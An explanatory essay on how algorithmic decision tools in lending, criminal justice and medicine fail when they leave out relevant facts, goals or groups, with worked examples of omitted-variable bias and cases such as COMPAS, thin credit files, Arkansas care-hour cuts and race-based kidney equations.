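# Omitted-Variable Failures in Algorithmic Decision Tools and Their Lessons for AI Objectives

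## How a decision tool is built and where something can be left out

A decision tool is a statistical or machine-learned score that an institution uses to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person. Lenders use such scores to grant credit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to help judges choose whom to release before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lived where courts used such a tool.

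Several of these tools have gone wrong because they lacked something that mattered. An omitted factor here means anything relevant to the outcome or the value of a decision that the tool does not represent. This is broader than the statistical term "omitted variable", which refers to a cause left out of an equation, because it includes missing goals as well as missing facts. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue that such gaps exist in almost every application, because the data cover only part of what decision-makers know and part of what they want. The two economists, who helped build a pretrial tool for New York City, blame careless construction for the poor record of these tools in US criminal justice. Many critics object to building such tools at all, on the ground that nobody can remove the bias from data that a biased system produced.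 In either case, it helps to know at which stage of building a tool things get left out, and a loan application illustrates the stages.

### One loan application

An applicant for a small loan might earn $20,000 a year and have rented the same flat for six years. She might also have savings, but the form has no box for them.

Her answers become the features, the information the tool takes as input. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a US bank regulator's guide for its examiners, lists common features such as length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income. In application scoring, each answer is assigned points, and the score is their total. Lenders also use credit reports, which can be incomplete. Some banks, for example, have not reported their customers' credit limits. A scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance as the limit, which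 makes him look closer to his limit than he is and can lower his score.

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. This is the target outcome, but records capture it only as specific events. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. An event like this is the label, the recorded quantity that the tool is trained to predict. The label is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. In lending, the label is fairly close to the target outcome. The gap can be much larger, as when a hospital's tool predicts medical spending instead of illness.

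The builders next train the tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that every machine-learning tool consists of two algorithms. The training algorithm takes a file of past cases in which both the features x and the label y are known, together with a rule for how heavily to penalise each kind of error. It produces the prediction algorithm, which takes the x of a new case and returns a predicted y. In ordinary linear regression, the least-squares fit is the training, and multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding the results is the prediction. Newer methods fit far more flexible shapes. To check that the fit does not merely reflect chance patterns in the file, builders hold back some of the cases and test on those. But the held-back cases come from the same file. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven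 Decision-making Algorithms* that a lender's file records defaults only for applicants whom it approved and who took the loan. No test on that file can show how the rejected applicants would have done.

The tool now gives the applicant a score, which estimates the true risk for a person with features x, written R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) in the notation of Liu and colleagues. The simplest policy is to refuse everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. The data do not determine t. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,500 and a default costs it $8,500. Lending breaks even at a default risk of 15%, because 0.85 × 1,500 = 0.15 × 8,500, so a lender that cares only about profit refuses anyone above that risk. A lender that also values first-time borrowers would set the threshold higher. The FDIC lets each bank set the threshold according to its appetite for risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe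 that setting it in the courts requires a normative judgment, which the tool's builders sometimes make alone.

The last step is the decision itself. A loan officer may override the recommendation, and the FDIC expects banks to track how those loans turn out.

### AUC and calibration

One of the two measures that builders commonly report for a score is AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaulted) above a random negative one. Suppose the tool gave risks of 30% and 10% to two past borrowers who defaulted, and 20%, 5% and 5% to three who repaid. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The 30% defaulter ranks above all three repayers and the 10% defaulter ranks above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

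A tool is calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. If it gives 200 people a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should default. A tool can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Doubling every score ruins the calibration but keeps the order the same, so the AUC doesn't change. A tool that gives everybody the average default rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Analysts also check calibration by group, for example whether men and women with the same score default equally often.

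Both grades compare the score with the label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Ground(less) Truth* that strong performance on a proxy is not enough to show that a tool predicts the target outcome, because nobody has recorded that outcome to compare the score with.

### The omitted-variable bias formula

The applicant's savings are an omitted factor of the classical kind, and statistics has an exact expression for what their absence does. Let y be the default risk, x income and z savings, and leave constants aside:

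y = βx + γz + error

Suppose that z rises on average by δ for each unit of x, so that z = δx + remainder. Substituting for z gives

y = (β + γδ)x + (γ × remainder + error)

The bracket at the end is uncorrelated with x, so a least-squares fit on x alone estimates β + γδ, where γδ is the omitted-variable bias. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents the result as Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, though Cochran credited Fisher. The formula is algebra about fitted lines and needs no assumption about how the data arose. The bias disappears if z has no bearing on y once x is accounted for (γ = 0), or if x and z do not move together (δ = 0). Collecting more applicants does not remove it, because more rows with the same columns only make the estimate of β + γδ more precise. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula from linear regression to machine learning. In both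 settings, the possible bias shrinks as the observed features explain more of the outcome.

In an invented example, someone with an income of $20,000 and no savings has a 20% risk of default. Each additional $10,000 of income lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and having savings lowers it by 5. Of people with an income of $20,000, 10% have savings, and this share rises by 20 points with each additional $10,000. So β = −2, γ = −5 and δ = 0.2, and a model that includes income but not savings gives income a coefficient of −2 + (−5 × 0.2) = −3.

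| Income | Share with savings | Risk without savings | Risk with savings | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 19.5% |
| $30,000 | 30% | 18% | 13% | 16.5% |
| $40,000 | 50% | 16% | 11% | 13.5% |
| $50,000 | 70% | 14% | 9% | 10.5% |
| $60,000 | 90% | 12% | 7% | 7.5% |

The applicant with savings and $20,000 a year has a true risk of 15%, so a lender with full information and a 15% cut-off would accept her. But the tool scores her at 19.5%, and the lender turns her away, along with everyone with savings who earns $30,000, whose true risk is 13%. The lender makes the opposite mistake at $40,000, where people without savings have a true risk of 16% but score 13.5%, so they receive loans that lose the lender money on average.

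This tool would still pass a calibration check perfectly. Exactly 19.5% of the people who score 19.5% default, and the scores on every other row match the default rates too. Its AUC is lower than it could be because it ranks some people in the wrong order. It gives a saver on $30,000 a higher risk (16.5%) than a non-saver on $50,000 (10.5%), although the saver's actual risk is 13% and the non-saver's is 14%. But an analyst without data on savings has no better ranking to compare it with.

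The "bias" in the formula's name refers to the estimated effect of income, and a forecast can be sound even when that estimate is off. For predicting default from income alone, −3 is the right slope. A line through the middle row with the "true" slope of −2 predicts default rates of 17.5% at $20,000, where 19.5% of people default, and 9.5% at $60,000, where 7.5% do. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes the same trade-off in medical models, where fixing a coefficient at its causal value reduces predictive accuracy. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, regard coefficients without a causal meaning as perfectly acceptable for many uses of prediction. The lender's total losses match its forecast, but the thrifty low earner is worse off because the lender treats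 her as an average member of her income bracket.

### When someone acts on the score

Leaving out savings can mislead people once they use the score to decide what to do about the risk. Suppose a charity raises incomes by $10,000 and, based on the tool's coefficient, expects defaults to fall by 3 points. If the recipients' savings stay the same, defaults fall by 2. If the recipients save some of the money, as richer people do, the fall may well be 3, and the "biased" number was the right one for the charity's purpose. *Linear Model and Extensions* describes these as two channels, one directly from x (income) to y (default) and the other through z (savings). The algebra is the same in both cases, so choosing the right number requires knowing why richer people have more savings.

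Omitting a variable can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) give the example of PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a particular woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a risk of 11%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", it gives 8%. The likely reason is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk of disease. PREDICT is not a linear model, so the formula fits only loosely, but the pattern is that of a negative β outweighed by a positive γδ. The 11% may be quite accurate as a forecast for women like her on medication, but it would be dangerous to treat it as a reason to stop the tablets. Van Geloven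 and colleagues present this as a misreading to guard against, and describe no patient harmed by it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* reports that reversed signs are common for blood-pressure drugs, and proposes keeping one model tuned for the initial forecast and another with causal effects for any change in treatment.

A score can also mislead when its coefficients are read correctly, because the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. Suppose a lender has one free place in debt counselling, which would lower one borrower's risk from 20% to 19% and another's from 12% to 6%. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first borrower, who would benefit less. Liu and colleagues write the two quantities as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention, and E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference the intervention makes. They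 accept that an institution may have good reasons to serve the worst-off first, but ask it to make that choice openly. The difference is harder to estimate than the risk because no person's record contains both outcomes. Past treatment also distorts the risk estimate, which is why a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk.

### When the link between x and z changes

The slope of −3 depends on δ, which can differ between populations and change over time. Suppose the lender takes its tool to a country where half of the people at every income have savings. Income and savings affect default exactly as before, so β and γ are unchanged, but δ is now zero and the correct slope is −2. At an income of $20,000, the average risk is 17.5%, but the tool still gives 19.5%. At $60,000, the average is 9.5%, but the tool gives 7.5%. A tool that looked perfectly calibrated at home now overstates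 risk for the poor and understates it for the rich, by two points at each of these incomes. A model that included savings would have remained accurate. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) makes the same point with a medical test, where the coefficients on the included features need different adjustments to stand in for the excluded ones if the relationship between high blood pressure and a heart condition differs between two populations.

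### Where an omission can enter

Savings were missing from the inputs, but a tool can lack something at other stages as well. The closest published classification, by Coston and colleagues, has three parts: attribute misalignment (unsuitable or missing features), target misalignment (predicting something other than what people intended) and population misalignment (data that do not represent the people the tool will score). Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five sources of bias in labels alone, most of which arise because earlier decisions changed the outcomes or hid them. In the three-part scheme the effects of past decisions fall under two headings, and missing goals share one with faulty labels. Since the remedies differ, it is clearer to separate five places:

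- Inputs: a fact that bears on the outcome never reaches the tool as a feature, whether because nobody recorded it or because someone chose to keep it out.
- Label: the recorded quantity differs from the target outcome, and the difference is label bias when it varies systematically between groups or cases.
- Past decisions: earlier treatment altered the outcomes in the file, or earlier refusals left some outcomes unobserved, which is the problem of selective labels.
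- Goals: the decision-maker cares about something that the tool's objective, the quantity it is built to predict well or to maximise, does not contain, and this missing goal or cost is an omitted payoff.
- Later conditions: the circumstances in which people use the tool come to differ from those in which its builders trained it, which is distribution shift.

Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment that helps to tell these apart, the Oracle Test, which they credit to Chouldechova and co-workers. One imagines that a tool predicts its label with perfect accuracy and considers which problems would remain. The missing box for savings would no longer matter to the applicant. But the label might still differ from what the lender wants to know, and the objective might still leave out something the lender values, because greater accuracy fixes neither problem.

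## Information the tool never receives

The lender in the loan example could fix its tool by adding a box for savings to the form. Collecting more data is the usual remedy for a missing feature, and it works only if someone can obtain the missing fact and the tool then uses it. Tools for bail, mortgages and home care have all used incomplete information, and more data would have helped some far more than others.

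### What COMPAS takes in

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It had scored more than a million people by 2018, when Dartmouth published *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

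The developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs, not the 137 that critics often cite. It says most of the 137 items help officials plan what support a person needs. Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) notes that the company publishes little about how the tool works, though attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a linear formula.

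Age matters a great deal in the Broward scores. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, race and sex. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether recidivism models measure much beyond youth.

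### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding concerned race. Its reporters matched the scores to court and jail records, and had two years of records for 7,214 people. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as having reoffended, and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
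| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe replied that these were the wrong statistics and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. The bottom row supports Northpointe's claim, since a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) compared reoffending rates at each of the ten scores and found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race.

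Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova showed that the two findings occur together whenever groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend.

Suppose that a share p of a group reoffends and the tool wrongly rates a fraction FNR of these people as low risk (the false negative rate). It then catches p(1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV be the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. For every reoffender it catches, the tool also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

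FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. With the figures for Black defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 45%. Changing only the base rate, from 51% to 39%, lowers the false positive rate to 27%, which closes most of the gap with the 23% that ProPublica found for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently reached the same impossibility result.

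The formula shows why missing features matter here, though neither side was arguing about them. If better inputs raised PPV to 90% for both groups and FNR stayed at 28%, the false positive rates would be about 8% and 5%. One would still be 1.6 times the other, but far fewer people who were not going to reoffend would receive a higher-risk score. With perfect prediction, both rates would be zero. The conflict between the two standards is severe in Broward County largely because the tool predicts reoffending poorly.

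ProPublica's data also contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that the way the reporters built their two-year file inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the top and bottom rows of the table but barely changes the two middle ones, so the disparity in error rates remains. All the rates count arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime, and better features would not fix this flaw in the label.

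Whether the scores harmed anyone in Broward County is disputed. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests but did not measure what judges would have done without the scores. Chouldechova showed that if a higher-risk rating always brought a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who do not reoffend, would equal the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rating added 30 days in jail, for example, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about six days more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. She also checked whether serious criminal records explained the difference in false positive rates, but it remained among people charged only with misdemeanours who had few prior offences.

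### Two features that match COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested how much COMPAS gained from its inputs. They gave 400 online workers short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend. The workers averaged 62% accuracy, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then trained a simple statistical model on the seven facts in the descriptions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) gives its accuracy as 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model using only age and number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

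Farid found it odd that accuracy stayed at about 65% no matter how much data they used. In Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* he said that this "suggests, but does not prove" that the data may hold no further signal. If so, the file doesn't contain whatever distinguishes a 25-year-old with two convictions who reoffends from one who doesn't.

That may well be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If the risk score uses six inputs, Dressel and Farid did not show that 135 additional facts about a person are worthless. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues make a similar objection about changeable circumstances such as drug use and work. COMPAS collects many of these, but few count towards the risk score, so COMPAS is not evidence that they fail to improve prediction. They add that a score based on age and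 criminal record gives a probation officer nothing to help the person change, because neither can change for the better.

The developer also suspected that Dressel and Farid had fitted and tested their two-feature model on the same people, which would overstate its accuracy. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, largely resolved this concern for simple models in general. They fitted a model with a few features on 6,214 Broward defendants, tested it on the 1,000 others whom Dressel and Farid had used, and found that it was 68% accurate.

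Accuracy is also a crude measure of what a feature adds. In an invented example, 100 people have the same age and criminal record, and 40 of them will reoffend. A tool that receives only those two features does best by predicting that nobody will reoffend, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose it then receives data on who has a job. Of the 50 people with jobs, 16 reoffend (32%), and of the 50 without, 24 do (48%). Both rates are below half, so the tool still predicts that nobody will reoffend, and its accuracy stays at 60%. But it can now rank the people without jobs as higher risk, which raises its AUC from 0.5 to 0.58. The new feature would be useful to a court that wanted to offer support to the riskiest half.

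Lin, Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other groups, 311 people under correctional supervision and 1,954 on probation, for whom they had scores on ten more risk factors, including education, employment and substance use. Adding these scores barely changed the accuracy of their statistical model but improved how well it ranked people by risk. Among the people on probation, 9% later went back to prison or jail, and 80% of those who did were in the half that the fuller model ranked as riskiest. It is therefore not proven that a model can do no better than it does with two features. In the Broward sample, however, 48% of people reoffended, so accuracy is a fairer measure there and the plateau at 65% is harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

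The accuracy of other risk tools has also plateaued. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. They also find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods at predicting crime, perhaps because the inputs are few and simple. If more flexible methods gain little from the same inputs, the inputs are probably what limits accuracy.

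The contents of the missing columns are much harder to identify. Some are facts that a court could record, such as whether a defendant has somewhere to live. A judge may notice others, such as remorse, that never enter the data. Still others are events that no questionnaire can record because they have not happened yet, such as a man losing his job four months after his release or a police car passing at the wrong moment. A plateau in accuracy looks the same whether the cause is a question nobody asked or an event that has not happened, so researchers can tell the two apart only by collecting the candidate facts and testing whether they improve the predictions.

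### Thin credit files

Lenders have better records than courts do, but not for everyone. A person who has had one credit card for two years has what the industry calls a thin file. Her score may be right on average for people like her but still be a poor predictor of whether she will repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this imprecision matters in the US mortgage market.

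The two economists had TransUnion credit reports for 50 million anonymised people, covering 2009 to 2017. They linked these to property records, lender data and a marketing file, from which they inferred minority status using names and addresses. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the economists looked at whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one of these. Among people who got mortgages, this substitute measure closely tracked mortgage default.

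VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted these defaults less well for disadvantaged groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

A gap like this could come from the data or from the formula, since a model fitted mostly to white and better-off borrowers may suit other people badly. To test the formula, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 credit-report variables on about 365,000 applicants. They fitted separate models for each group and also reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither step narrowed the gap noticeably, even with machine learning, so legal limits on using race in credit scoring are not the main cause.

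Differences in the files themselves explained much more, accounting for 46% of the gap between minority and other applicants and about half of the gap by income. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made a person's future harder to predict, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a severe default on file.

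Noise in scores hurts good borrowers even when a lender interprets everyone's score sensibly. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's best estimate of an applicant is a weighted average of her signals and her group's average, with less weight on noisier signals. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes its variance almost five times as large.

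On an invented scale of creditworthiness, the average applicant in either group is at 50, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 70 or above. Two applicants each have a score of 80. The first applicant's score is precise enough for the lender to give it a weight of 0.8, so the lender estimates her at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 and approves her. The noise in the second applicant's score is 2.2 times as large, which lowers the weight to about 0.45 and the estimate to about 64, so the lender refuses her. Like the saver on a low income, the second applicant loses because the lender has to rely on an average.

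To estimate the effect of better information, the two economists simulated a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. Approvals for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because more precise scores also identified some loans that lenders should have refused.

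These results imply that lenders have denied mortgages to real applicants who could have repaid them, although the number comes from a model, not a count of people. The model assumes bell-shaped noise and perfectly competitive lenders, and it leaves out interest rates. It also assumes the additional precision without showing where a lender would get it.

The missing information may be difficult to get. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records, which traditional credit bureaus do not usually see, to the models, but this did not reduce the gap between groups. The part of the gap that thin and damaged files could not explain was concentrated among people with no default on record. This may be because poorer and minority households have less stable incomes, so more of their first defaults result from shocks that happen after they apply, which a longer file would not do much to predict.

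Rent and bank-account records are more promising. A renter with one credit card may have paid her landlord on time for ten years without any credit bureau having a record of it. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, reported in 2019 that data on bank-account cash flow predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores at the six lenders it studied. But new data narrows the gap only if it improves predictions more for people with thin files than for everyone else, and payday records did not. Adding features can even make a score worse if the label it is trained to predict is a poor proxy for the intended outcome.

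Thin files also tend to stay thin. When lenders refuse someone, she adds no repayments to her file, so her score will be just as noisy when she applies again. Blattner and Nelson argue that disadvantaged groups may need more opportunities to build a credit record, because better scoring methods alone may not be enough. Some lender would have to give them credit before the data justified the risk.

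### Care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas the missing facts were already in people's medical files. The state's Medicaid programme pays aides to help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm, which used the answers to a long assessment to sort people into tiers, each with a set number of hours.

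Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 on Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. A nurse had allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the most the programme allowed. The algorithm cut her hours to 32, although her condition had not improved.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of recipients, and the lawsuit revealed errors in the software. The supplier had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Someone needed to check that the software used the data it had, not collect more, since any doctor could have confirmed either diagnosis. Even correct code would not have restored everyone's hours, because many of the cuts followed from the tiers as designed.

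The harm here is clear. The people who sued over the method described going without food and remaining in soiled clothes. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the method to them. In May 2018 a county judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm. But the courts objected that the state had adopted the rule without properly telling the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. They did not decide how accurate such a tool has to be, and their reasoning would not have prevented the state from adopting the same algorithm again with proper notice.

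## Race, sex and age left out on purpose

The Arkansas software ignored diabetes by mistake, but designers also leave facts out deliberately. They most often omit protected characteristics, traits such as race, sex and age that the law restricts as grounds for treating people differently. Researchers call this blinding. Lending shows why people wanted blinding. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), US credit managers before the 1970s relied on intuition, and women typically needed a man to co-sign, even if they earned the household's income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from relying on sex or marital status, and Congress later added race, age and other traits.

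Removing race, sex or age from a tool's data can fail in two ways. The remaining features may carry much of the same information, so the tool still sorts people by the trait. If they don't carry it, the score is wrong for a group whose actual risk differs.

### What happens when the column goes

In an invented example, a lender has records on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. Some 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted, for reasons the records do not contain. Where people live has no effect on default, but most of group A live in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. The lender deletes the group column and trains its tool on neighbourhood alone.

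| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Defaults | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 people | 20 people | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12% |
| South | 20 people | 80 people | 2 + 16 = 18 | 18% |

With a cut-off of 15%, the lender refuses everyone in the south, which means 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Living in the south seems to add 6 points of risk, although it adds none. The 6 points are again the omitted-variable bias γδ. Belonging to group B adds 10 points (γ), and group B's share of the population is 0.6 higher in the south (δ), so γδ = 10 × 0.6 = 6.

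To illustrate the other failure, suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same age and criminal record, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women will reoffend. A tool that does not use sex gives everyone the average risk, (400 + 60)/1,000 = 46%. It understates the men's risk by 4 points and overstates the women's by 16, because the group has more men. A court that detained everyone above 40% would detain all the women, even though their actual risk is 30%. The tool would pass a calibration check on all 1,000 people, and the error would show up only if men and women were checked separately.

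This error shrinks as the other features predict the trait better. If they predicted it perfectly, the tool would score people as if the column were still there, and deleting it would achieve nothing. Most tools fall in between, so they keep some of this error and still score people partly by the trait. In the lending example, group B's average score is 16.8%, higher than group A's 13.2% but lower than group B's actual default rate of 20%.

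### Sex in recidivism scores

The pattern in the invented court also occurs with real tools. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing equitable algorithms* that common recidivism tools tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's when they ignore sex. Courts may then jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores indicate.

In the best-known court case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected that a score did use sex. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totaling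 eleven years, six of them in prison.

Loomis and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because its developer keeps the method secret. Loomis argued that the software treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that men and women took the same assessment, and that the software then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a tool that did not distinguish men from women would misclassify both, so using sex served defendants as well as the courts. Loomis had argued that an accurate generalisation can still be unconstitutional. He cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had statistics on young men's drinking. The Wisconsin justices did not have to address this argument, because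 Loomis had brought a due process claim, not an equal protection claim. They also found no proof that the judge had relied on his sex. The ruling leaves open whether a state may score men and women differently. It is also disputed whether COMPAS harmed Loomis, since the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

The court's argument about accuracy is sound for recidivism tools in general, but it is doubtful for COMPAS. If the state described the software correctly, a score of 7 ranks a woman against other women, so it may represent a lower risk than a man's 7. ProPublica's figures from Broward County are consistent with this, since women there were 19% more likely to get a medium or high score than men of similar age and criminal record who reoffended equally often. Including sex in the calculation does not guarantee that a score means the same risk for both sexes.

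### Diabetes screening without race

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured the harm of leaving race and ethnicity out of a medical prediction model. Testing for type 2 diabetes takes time and money, and earlier research suggested that a typical patient benefits from a test if her risk is above 1.5%. The researchers trained two models on a national health survey of about 18,000 adults to predict who had diabetes. One used age and body mass index (BMI), and the other also used race and ethnicity.

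The model without race underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, too low for a test, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, but the true rate for such patients was 1.3%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had one that was not worth doing. The model with race did not make these systematic errors.

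These are counts of wrong recommendations in a simulation, not of patients harmed, though the researchers note that common diabetes calculators do ignore race. The harm to each patient may also be small, because those who get the wrong advice are mostly close to the threshold, where testing makes little difference either way. If the benefit of a test is proportional to how far a patient's risk exceeds 1.5%, a patient at 2% gains only a third as much as one at 3%.

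Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that blinding may sometimes be justified despite its harms. A calculator that asks for a patient's race could encourage the belief that races differ by nature, and many of these patients already distrust the health system. The researchers object mainly to designers who require blinding without working out whom it harms.

### The race term in kidney tests

For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with equations that included race, but they later stopped. Measuring how much blood the kidneys filter is slow, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests weak kidneys, but people with more muscle also produce more creatinine. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function. A widely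 used equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for every Black patient by 1.159.

The evidence was weak for the usual explanation, that Black people had more muscle. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu et al., 2021) adjusted for body composition and many other influences on creatinine in about 1,250 patients, and a racial difference in creatinine remained. The race term was a proxy for something nobody had identified, and it was the same for a slight woman and a heavily built man.

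The race multiplier also delayed treatment. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A creatinine level that gave other patients an estimate of 18 gave a Black patient 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so she couldn't start building up waiting time until her kidneys got worse.

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves out race. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, tested the alternatives that year on about 4,000 people whose kidney function had been measured directly. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

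| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation nearly doubled the size of the error for Black participants and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation spread the error between the groups, much as the average did for men and women in the invented court. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to underdose a drug or reject a healthy donor.

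Inker and colleagues added a second blood marker, cystatin C, whose level depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. The equation that used both markers without race was more accurate than those based on creatinine alone, and it left smaller differences between the groups.

The old equation harmed Black transplant candidates because its race term reduced their credited waiting time. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had received credit, averaging two years each.

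### Apple Card

Lenders may not use race or sex, so complaints about credit scores usually concern the features they can use. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap with his wife's limit. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

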